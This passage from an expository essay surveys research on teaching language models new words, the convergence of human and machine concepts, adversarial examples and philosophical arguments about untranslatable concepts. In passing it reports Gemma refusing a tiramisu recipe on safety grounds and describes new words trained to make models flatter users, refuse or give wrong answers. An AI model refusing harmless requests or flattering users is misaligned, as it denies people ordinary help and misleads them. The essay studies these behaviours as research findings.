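2. Put the word into ordinary requests, such as "How do I get promoted? Give me a $w$ answer."
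3. Pair each request $x$ with a chosen response $y_c$ that shows the concept and a rejected response $y_r$ that doesn't.
4. Freeze all the model's weights and adjust only $E_w$, so that the chosen responses become more likely relative to the rejected ones.
5. Use the word in new requests.

Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, write out the loss that works best. Let $r(y)$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of response $y$. Then

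$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(y_c) - r(y_r)]\big) - \log \sigma\big(\beta\, r(y_c)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The first term rewards a growing gap between the two responses. By itself, it would allow both to become less likely as long as the rejected one fell further, so the second term rewards making the chosen one more likely. Before training, both changes are zero and the loss is about 1.39. With $\beta = 0.2$, raising the chosen response by 5 and lowering the rejected one by 5 reduces the loss to 0.44.

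Because the other weights don't change, the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent. The user decides when to use the word and can combine it with others, as in "a $w$ answer, but short".

### The first three words

Hewitt and colleagues tried the method on one of Google's Gemma models. They used two of the three new words to teach the model a human concept. The first replaced "ensure" in requests such as "ensure that the response is between 400 and 600 words". Gemma never met the length limits on the test questions when the request used "ensure", but met them much more often when it used the new word.

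The second word was for diversity. For each question, a stronger model wrote a series of responses, each meant to differ from those before it. The chosen response was the latest in the series, and the rejected one was the response just before it. The test was to guess a number from 1 to 9. Guessing at random finds the right number within 10 tries 69% of the time, since $1 - (8/9)^{10} \approx 0.69$. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even with 100 tries it had only about a 20% chance of finding the number. The new word made its guesses far more varied. But Gemma may not have learned *diversity*, because a word meaning "avoid the most typical answer" would also help here.

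Only the third word, $\text{good}_M$, conveyed a concept from the machine to people. Gemma scored several of its own responses to each question, and the word was trained to distinguish the highest-scored responses from the lowest-scored ones. Requests for "extremely $\text{good}_M$" responses led to an average score of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not $\text{good}_M$" ones. The good responses were effusive, and in a typical bad one Gemma refused, on safety grounds, to give a tiramisu recipe.

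The difference is modest, partly because Gemma gives most things a 4. The comparison also doesn't show whether the ordinary word "good" would have worked as well. To show that people had learned Gemma's concept, the experimenters would have needed to test whether people using the new word could predict Gemma's scores.

### Asking the model what the word means

Finding the existing words closest to a trained embedding is a poor way to translate it. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) found that trained input vectors could perform a task almost as well as the best available vectors while their nearest words spelled out an unrelated text. For example, the words nearest to a vector for classifying sentiment read as an instruction to flip the sentiment.

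In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) instead asked the model what the word meant. They trained seven words on Gemma-3-4B, each with 2,100 examples, and tested them on 100 new questions. They then asked Gemma for synonyms and had it answer twelve questions about each word. Another model condensed the answers for each word into an instruction. To check the synonyms and instructions, they used what they call plug-in evaluation, putting each one in place of the word and measuring the effect.

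The table shows how much of the gap between Gemma's normal behaviour and the training examples each new word closed. For instance, Gemma normally wrote 42.9 sentences, while the training examples averaged 1.2. The single-sentence word brought Gemma down to 1.9, closing 98% of the gap.

| Behaviour | New word | Written instruction | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
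| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The words clearly work, and so do most of the instructions. But a high score doesn't show that Gemma knew what the word meant. The questionnaire included the request "Give me a $w$ answer", so Gemma's replies often displayed the behaviour as well as describing it. In one reply, Gemma described flattery answers as "almost robotic, and often overly formal". In others, it gave the user many compliments. The model that wrote the instruction received all of these replies and recommended opening with a compliment, which closed the whole gap. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that something similar happened with "like".

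Plug-in evaluation also measures only one effect at a time, so it can't distinguish between different concepts that both produce wrong answers. The training examples for wrong answers contained factual errors and fatal flaws. The instruction derived from Gemma's replies was to write random words or strings of characters, yet it scored higher than the new word.

Several of Gemma's synonyms for the new words seem to describe the existing word each embedding started from. The new word for frequent use of "like" started as a copy of "single", and its synonyms were *solitary*, *lone*, *isolated*, *single* and *alone*. The new word for short answers started as a copy of "accurate", and its synonyms included *exact*, *precise* and *accurate*.

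The experiment also can't show that existing words are inadequate, because the experimenters produced the training examples with English instructions such as "Be as concise as possible." Park and colleagues compared new words with plain instructions on another model, Mistral 7B. For short answers, a new word closed 95.5% of the gap and a plain instruction closed 94.8%. For answers suited to children, the plain instruction did better, closing 85.7% of the gap compared with 69.2% for the new word.

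### The case of "lack"

The most striking synonym, *lack*, came from an informal early experiment with a new word for single-sentence answers. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms, its reply wrongly described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed *absence*, *void* and *lack* among others. They tried the prompt "Give me a lack answer" anyway. Gemma ended its tiramisu recipe with "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." Its average answer length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the length of the training examples.

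The effect carried over to Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had never encountered the new word, and its median answer dropped from 37 sentences to 4. According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the work, asking Gemma in plain English for a single-sentence answer doesn't produce the same terse tone, so in that respect "lack" describes the trained word better than that request does.

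Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that looks unrelated to a human reader but has a similar effect on models. The form of the request doesn't explain the effect, because Gemma's answers still averaged 42.8 sentences with "Give me a record answer". But nobody asked people what they would write if told to give a "lack answer", and some might well guess that it should leave things out. Intuition is a poor guide here, since people did much better than chance at guessing the labels that a network gave to apparently meaningless images.

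Even if "lack" suggests brevity only to models, that isn't evidence of a machine-only concept. People have the concept of a brief answer, but may not associate it with this word. The transfer to Gemini is also less surprising because Google made both models and may have trained them on similar data.

### Using a word and recognizing what it names

Concepts are reusable, so a word for a concept should work in sentences other than those used to train it. Hewitt and colleagues found that words trained with a single form of request closed 101% of the gap on that form, averaged over five behaviours, but only 75% across a set of differently worded requests. Training with sixteen forms, some negated, and limiting the embedding's size raised the latter figure to 105%.

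Recognising a behaviour is a harder test of a new word. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) tested whether a model could use the word to tell which responses showed the behaviour, and whether its comparisons stayed the same when the order of the responses was swapped. Words trained only through "Give me a $w$ answer" failed in 11 of 12 combinations of model, concept and training method. Words trained on questions about the behaviour, such as whether a response contained it, nearly always passed.

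The models still couldn't reliably describe what these better-trained words meant. Africa and Holmes trained one on reckless advice about extreme sports in each of three larger models, then asked for its meaning 90 times. Qwen's most common answer was "imbalance", though "risky" and "careless" also appeared. Gemma's was "understand". OLMo's were "entity" and "object", which are close to "thing", the word whose embedding they had used as the starting point. Yet when a question used the new word, all three models could recognize the reckless responses with high accuracy. A poor description is therefore weak evidence that a model can't use a word.

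### What frozen weights show

Training a new embedding doesn't change how the model turns input vectors into responses. If the word makes Gemma flatter people on questions outside the training set, Gemma could already flatter them given a suitable input. Berthon and colleagues say informally that the frozen weights must already contain the circuits the task needs.

An embedding can bring a lot of information of its own, so one that works doesn't show that the model already had the concept. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, trained a separate input vector for each of many texts until a frozen model could reproduce the text from it. With Llama-3.1-8B, this worked for book passages of up to 1,568 tokens. It also worked for up to 792 tokens of randomly chosen words, a sequence the model can't have known beforehand.

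A vector of 2,048 16-bit numbers holds 32,768 bits. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,256 takes about 17 bits, so the vector could in principle specify about 1,930 tokens. *Progressive Cramming* (2026) found that capacity also depends on the frozen model, and falls when the model has fewer layers. It attributes the capacity to how easily a vector can steer the model's attention, not to a dense encoding of meaning.

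A word that works on new questions must do more than store answers. Sastre and Rosá (2026), in *Concept Tokens*, treat memorizing a text as the limiting case of learning a word from one definition, and argue that training on many definitions forces the embedding to capture what they share. They trained a word on 20 paragraphs about hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up, without any examples of the behaviour. Using this word to tell Llama 3.1 8B to hallucinate raised the share of made-up answers from 28.7% to 31.2%, and using it to tell the model not to reduced the share to 21.9%. The model also gave fewer correct answers when told not to hallucinate, because it declined to answer more often. The ordinary word "hallucinations" had much the same effect.

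Generalization of this kind is good evidence that the model already had the general abilities needed to respond to the word, but it doesn't show that the model used the concept before. Most people can write a sentence without the letter "e" when asked, even if they have never grouped sentences that way. Similarly, a model might combine several existing abilities for the first time when it receives the new embedding.

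Success also doesn't show that the embedding captures one concept, because training rewards anything that separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones. Africa and Holmes trained words on toxic replies paired with civil rewrites, which also differed in register, and the poor results suggest that the words never separated toxicity from register. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, likewise found biased features in trained prompts that accompanied biased predictions.

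The most machine-like concept in the follow-up study may also be a bundle of simpler concepts. Hewitt and colleagues trained three words together, for short responses, responses with many numbers, and responses to which a Gemini model assigned a higher probability than a reference response. Used alone, the third word led Gemma to meet the probability target 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. But 63% of the responses to the third word were also short. When the request also asked for numbers, only 4% were short and only 24% met the probability target.

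Hewitt and colleagues point to the 4% as evidence that the word doesn't simply mean "short". That is fair, but the drop to 24% suggests that shortness had some effect. Adding numbers may also make a response less probable, so comparing responses of the same length would help to separate the two explanations.

To show that a model used a concept before anyone taught it the word, researchers would have to identify the activations that the word produces, find the same activations in ordinary requests that don't contain the word, and intervene on them there.

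## Whether human and machine concepts will converge

Hewitt and colleagues want new words partly because they expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as models improve. Other researchers expect the gap to close, because people and models learn about the same world and their concepts should become more alike as each gets better at predicting it. If these researchers are right, fewer concepts will need new words over time.

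### Models that agree on what is near what

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known version of this idea. It proposes that neural networks with different training goals, data and even kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Pictures and captions are like shadows cast by the same events.

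Their measure compares neighbours. A vision model turns $n$ pictures into vectors, and a language model does the same with their captions. Let $N^V(i)$ be the $k$ pictures that the vision model places closest to picture $i$, and $N^L(i)$ the $k$ pictures whose captions the language model places closest to caption $i$. The score is the average overlap:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N^V(i) \cap N^L(i)|}{k}.$$

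If the two models agree on two of a picture's ten nearest neighbours, that picture scores 0.2.

Among 78 vision models, those that solved more of a standard set of visual tasks had representations more similar to each other. On captioned pictures from Wikipedia, language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models. The highest agreement score was only 0.16, meaning that the two models shared an average of 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours for each item, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between this score and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference.

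"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes of convergence between models. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so general-purpose models have fewer ways to differ. Larger models are more likely to find the best solution, if there is one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which further narrows the range of representations they are likely to learn.

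Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for an idealized world, in which every event has exactly one picture and one caption. Each model learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. With enough data, the similarity it assigns to observations $a$ and $b$ approaches, up to a constant,

$$K(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability of finding the two close together. If $P(a)$ and $P(b)$ are both 0.1 and $P(a,b)$ is 0.05, the pair occurs five times as often as chance would predict. Because pictures and captions both correspond one to one with events, this ratio is the same for both, and the two models arrive at the same similarities.

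Colours provide a small test outside this idealized world. Huh and colleagues estimated how similar colours are in two ways, once from how often they occur near each other in images and once from language models. Both sets of similarities roughly matched the way people perceive colours.

Real pictures and captions don't correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues ask whether language can describe the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, and how a picture could convey a belief in freedom of speech. They expect agreement to rise only as far as the shared information allows. Their argument also applies only to systems that perform many tasks, which excludes a network that only plays chess. Such a specialist may do better with shortcuts that are useless elsewhere.

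### How much the models share

Raw similarity scores can rise with a model's size even if nothing else changes. When layers are wide, some measures give positive scores to unrelated representations. One is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between inputs in one representation with those in the other. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, which raises the best score by chance. Similarly, one roll of a die averages 3.5, but the best of ten rolls averages about 5.8.

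Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for both effects by shuffling the captions many times and recomputing the best match each time. They set a threshold $\tau$ that the scores from shuffled captions exceed only about 5% of the time. The calibrated score is $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, or zero if the observed score $s$ is below $\tau$, so a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which things are near each other but not on how far apart they are, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

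The correction may remove too much. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that calibrating the best match over all layers can erase a trend in CKA, because the chance level of that best match also varies between models. In one family of language models, calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared only the middle or last layers, the trend kept its direction after calibration. They regard convergence in overall structure as an open question.

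Agreement about neighbours also depends on the number of candidates. If a collection of a thousand pictures contains only one other car, both models may pick it as a car's nearest neighbour. Among millions, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the large collections.

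A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times the chance level, so the two models agree somewhat even at this scale. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every scale. When they kept the neighbourhood at 1% of the collection as the collection grew, the score stayed stable. Shi and colleagues likewise argue that the score dropped at least partly because ten neighbours cover a much smaller region in a larger collection. Both analyses imply that the original score measured fairly coarse agreement.

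Koepke and colleagues also tested whether better descriptions would bring vision and language models into closer agreement, using pictures from ImageNet with generated captions of up to 500 words. Agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. When all pairs of pictures were ranked by similarity, agreement between vision and language models reached only 51–58% of the agreement between vision models. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

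Their own figures complicate this conclusion. Within a single category, such as one breed of dog, agreement between vision and language models was 77–85% of the level among vision models. Between category averages, it was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. By this measure, vision and language models agree about as well on details within a category as on the relations between categories. They differ most in the ranking of all pairs, which mixes both kinds of comparison.

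Researchers also disagree about whether newer models continue the trend. Koepke and colleagues examined 55 language models and found that recent ones with higher scores on knowledge and reasoning tests no longer agreed more with vision models. However, they used the original Wikipedia captions, many of which describe the picture badly. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, compared 21 language models on several collections. The correlation between general knowledge and agreement with a vision model was 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions but 0.66 on careful descriptions written by people. It was still 0.59 after they cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length, so accuracy seems to matter more than detail. Scores on a mathematics test did not correlate significantly with agreement, perhaps because arithmetic has little to do with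 what things look like.

A single caption is also a noisy sample of what someone could write about a picture. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) reports that language models differ in how consistently they represent several captions of one scene and that correcting for this changes which models appear closest to vision.

With good captions, Herbst and colleagues found neighbour scores above 0.3 between separate vision and language models. That is higher than the score between the two halves of CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, but well below the roughly 0.5 they found between models with the same kind of input. The agreement is substantial for systems that have never shared any data, but it is still partial. The trend with ability is also weaker and more dependent on the test than it appeared in the original graphs.

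Even complete agreement among models wouldn't show that they share human concepts. Models could converge on an arrangement that people don't use, and a shared arrangement doesn't show whether each model is responding to wolves or to the snow in pictures of them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly warns that the hypothesis may treat spurious correlation as representation, and calls for an analysis of the tasks that representations serve.

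### When translation is guaranteed

Alignment researcher John Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides the hypothesis into two claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away from it, and that these summaries are the concepts people typically use. The second is that a wide variety of minds will learn to use approximately the same summaries.

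Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when one mind's concepts are bound to be recoverable from another's. They represent a concept as a latent variable $\Lambda$, something a model infers and doesn't observe directly. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two observations, such as the detailed states of two distant parts of a gas in equilibrium. A natural latent meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once we know $\Lambda$, neither observation tells us anything more about the other, so $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.
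- **Redundancy:** either observation alone is enough to determine $\Lambda$, so $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$.

Temperature approximately meets both conditions. Someone can work it out from either part of the gas, and once they know it, the molecules in one part give no further information about those in the other.

Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, and that each has a latent that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent must be a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is natural. If hers is natural, redundancy means that $X_1$ and $X_2$ each determine it, so it is part of the information they share. Bob's latent captures all of that information, by mediation, and so determines Alice's. Conversely, Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's latent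 must therefore be computable from either one, which is the redundancy condition. Versions of both results hold when the conditions are only approximately true.

The guarantee holds in only one direction. Suppose Alice and Bob each see the same two photographs of a bicycle, and the photographs share no information except its colour. Alice's latent is the colour, and Bob's is the colour plus every scratch visible in the first photograph. Both satisfy mediation, and Alice's latent can be determined from Bob's, but the scratches cannot be inferred from the colour. A model could likewise contain every natural concept that people have and also many others. The theorem supports a large M ∩ H without implying that M − H is empty.

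The theorem also doesn't guarantee that translation is easy. A function from Bob's latent to Alice's may exist but be as hard to compute as the key to an encrypted document. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. Grandmasters and AlphaZero disagree about who will win from many positions, so it doesn't cover the cases where researchers most want to find new concepts.

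Whether minds settle on natural latents is an empirical question. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of Wentworth's programme, separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from the particular mathematics used to describe them. Readers of the original proposal raised human counterexamples in the discussion reproduced with *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. One points out that some ancient cultures had no concept of zero, and that people may now be missing something equally natural. Another doubts that *justice* is as natural as *tree*, because it probably depends on human social instincts.

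According to a reply in the same discussion, not every mind will use every natural abstraction; islanders near the equator, for example, may never need a concept of snow. But on this view natural abstractions are separate from one another, so two people can't have intuitive concepts of snow that are almost but not quite the same. This would explain how a child can learn a word from a few examples. The view fits *snow* better than *cup* and *mug*, where people's boundaries do differ slightly. The discussion also contains a distinction between the hypothesis that some abstractions are useful to almost any mind and the stronger hypothesis that only one set of abstractions is. Full convergence requires the stronger hypothesis, but the evidence from neural networks favours the weaker one.

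### Patterns that people don't see

The best-known evidence for a lasting difference comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that people barely notice but that make a model give a wrong answer. For example, changing a few pixel values can make a network label a dog as a frog. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT argued that the network is often responding to real patterns in the data, whereas many researchers had for years treated these errors as malfunctions.

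They started with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each photograph, they chose a class at random, altered the pixels slightly until a trained network assigned the picture to that class, and changed the label to match. The training set then looked badly mislabelled, with obvious dogs labelled as ships and trucks as cats. A new network trained only on these pictures classified 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labelled test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network with normal training.

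A second version changed the labels systematically, so that every dog, for instance, was labeled "frog". A network that learned from what people see in these pictures would label dogs as frogs in the test. The new network still classified 43.7% of the test photographs correctly. It must have learned from the faint alterations, and what it learned must also be present in ordinary photographs of frogs. Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns non-robust features, because they predict the class well but a tiny change can reverse them.

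This looks like a good case for M − H. It also shows that machines can converge with one another without converging with people, since the second network learned patterns that the first had used and that no person had noticed.

In a 2020 paper, the philosopher Cameron Buckner asked whether these features are real patterns in the world or artefacts of the way deep networks process images. A lens flare, for example, is an artefact because it appears in the photograph but not in the scene, yet it carries information about the position of the sun. Even if a feature appears reliably and helps with prediction, it may therefore still be an artefact.

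Several tests would help distinguish real patterns from artifacts of the equipment. A real pattern should remain useful when someone photographs the same kinds of object with other cameras or stores the pictures in another format. It should also be useful to systems that learn in quite different ways. The best test would be to measure the pattern without a neural network and explain why it goes with the class, as Goodfire's researchers tried to do when they measured the length of DNA fragments directly. A pattern that disappears whenever the network or the camera changes probably comes from the equipment.

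Later work has qualified the original result without overturning it. In a published discussion of the paper, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learned nothing useful, so some adversarial examples are just bugs. Gabriel Goh found that some of the useful signal in the random version of the experiment came from ordinary features that had leaked into the alterations, though the systematic version didn't have this problem. In 2023, Ang Li and colleagues tested the features on networks that learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of pictures, and found them far less useful there. They describe the features as shortcuts specific to one way of training.

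That counts against treating them as general patterns that any good learner would discover. It doesn't show that they are artefacts in Buckner's sense, because a pattern can be real and still help with only one kind of task. It is also unclear whether they are concepts. A feature that helps to recognize frogs in one collection of small photographs has a narrow use, and nobody has shown what, if anything, the images containing it have in common.

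### Does scale close the gap?

Hewitt and colleagues argue that the gap between human and machine concepts narrowed only while models were catching up with people. Models that exceed people, as AlphaGo and the protein-folding program AlphaFold do, will probably widen it, since by definition they do things people don't yet know how to do. Adversarial examples will probably continue to exist, and people can't reason about why one meaningless word in a prompt changes a model's answer. Hewitt and colleagues are responding to the view that the gap will close by itself, which extrapolates from the progress of language models. A few years ago these models could barely write a coherent paragraph, and now they write poems, emails and software. If that trend continued, M ∩ H would grow until no concepts were left outside it.

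Superhuman performance doesn't require machine-only concepts, so the second argument's inference from ability to concepts is too quick. A model may outperform people by being faster, remembering more or making fewer mistakes with concepts everyone has. A pocket calculator is far better than any person at long division without using an unfamiliar idea, and AlphaGo's strength came partly from search. Superhuman performance does make machine-only concepts more likely, because a useful concept is one way to get better.

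The evidence for convergence doesn't refute Hewitt and colleagues either. Most of it compares models with other models. If capable models are approaching an accurate picture of the world, their concepts will move closer to people's only where people's concepts are accurate too. A culture that has the concept of zero and one that lacks it are learning about the same numbers, but as the first learns more, its concepts move further from the second's. A model could therefore acquire more of the concepts that people have while also acquiring more that they lack, so that both the overlap and M − H grow.

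Training affects which of these happens. Language models learn from human writing, so training rewards them for using human categories even where other categories would predict the physical world better. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to build systems that think as people do, so models may become humanlike even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Neither pressure applies to a system like AlphaZero, which learned without human games. Systems that learn from measurements or their own experience will probably develop more machine-only concepts than those that learn mainly from text.

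Researchers could get better evidence by repeating the same comparison with people across models of increasing ability, from below human level at a task to well above it. If Hewitt and colleagues are right, agreement with people will rise at first and then fall. If it kept rising or levelled off, that would favour convergence. The comparison would need tasks on which models exceed people, but most similarity studies use pictures of everyday objects, which people already recognize very well.

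### Could a concept be beyond us?

If models acquire concepts that people lack, people might still learn them. A stronger claim is that some concepts are beyond human understanding in principle. The philosopher Donald Davidson gave the classic argument against one version of this claim in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974).

Davidson ties having a set of concepts to having a language, so two sets of concepts differ only if translation between the languages fails. If it failed completely, we would need some reason to think that the other speakers had a language at all, and the obvious one is that their sentences are mostly true. But we grasp what it is for a foreign sentence to be true by connecting it with a sentence we understand. For example, "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. Davidson concludes that we can't make sense of a language that is largely true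 and wholly untranslatable.

Davidson makes a different argument about partial failure, which is more relevant to machine learning. To interpret anyone, we have to assume that they agree with us about most things. We can then usually describe a remaining difference as one of either concepts or beliefs. For example, ketches and yawls are both boats with two masts, but the masts are placed slightly differently. If a friend looks at a ketch and admires the "yawl", he may have misjudged the position of the mast, or he may use the word differently. We can't tell which from this one remark.

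Very little of this counts against machine-only concepts. AlphaZero and a grandmaster share the board, the rules and the aim of the game, which is the kind of common ground Davidson requires. A few unfamiliar concepts against that background would not make AlphaZero's conceptual scheme alien to ours. AlphaZero also has no language, so someone who accepts Davidson's link between concepts and language would deny that it has concepts at all. The looser definition, in which a concept is a reusable way of grouping or judging things, doesn't require that a concept be translatable into sentences.

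The argument about partial failure describes a practical difficulty. When AlphaZero prefers a quiet queen move and a grandmaster doesn't, AlphaZero may have a concept that the player lacks, or the two may evaluate a familiar idea differently. Davidson thought that there is no general way to distinguish these cases. Researchers have more evidence with a model than with a stranger's speech, because they can test whether the same internal pattern affects the model's choices in many positions. That helps to show that the model uses a reusable grouping, but someone still has to decide how different the grouping must be to count as a new concept.

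The first argument is also open to an objection, because Davidson moves from what we could recognize as a language to what there could be. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel imagines people who never develop mentally beyond the age of nine. They have a language and can discuss many things, but they could never understand general relativity. If one of them used Davidson's argument to conclude that nothing lay beyond their understanding, the conclusion would be false. Nagel sees no reason to rule out that we are in the same position relative to some other possible mind.

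A concept could exceed human memory or perception without belonging to a wholly alien conceptual scheme. Whether people can understand such a concept depends on what help they may use. One example from the discussion of Wentworth's proposal is the DNA shared by trees of one kind. This DNA is a real pattern with many consequences, and although it is far too long for anyone to keep in mind, biologists can name it, measure parts of it and reason about it. Similarly, people can't see the pixel changes in an adversarial example, but software can amplify them until they are visible.

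Failures to understand can also be temporary. Another contribution to that discussion describes traditional Polynesian navigators, who track a voyage by imagining a third island and following its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought the island was an emergency refuge, although it sometimes didn't exist. The navigators had great difficulty with maps drawn from above. Both methods guided ships across the same ocean, and others eventually worked out what the island was for, which revealed the anthropologists' mistake.

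All such efforts might fail for a concept in a model, and people could then use that concept only by running the model on each case. Similarly, a driver who stops whenever the oil light comes on makes good use of the sensor without knowing what oil pressure is.
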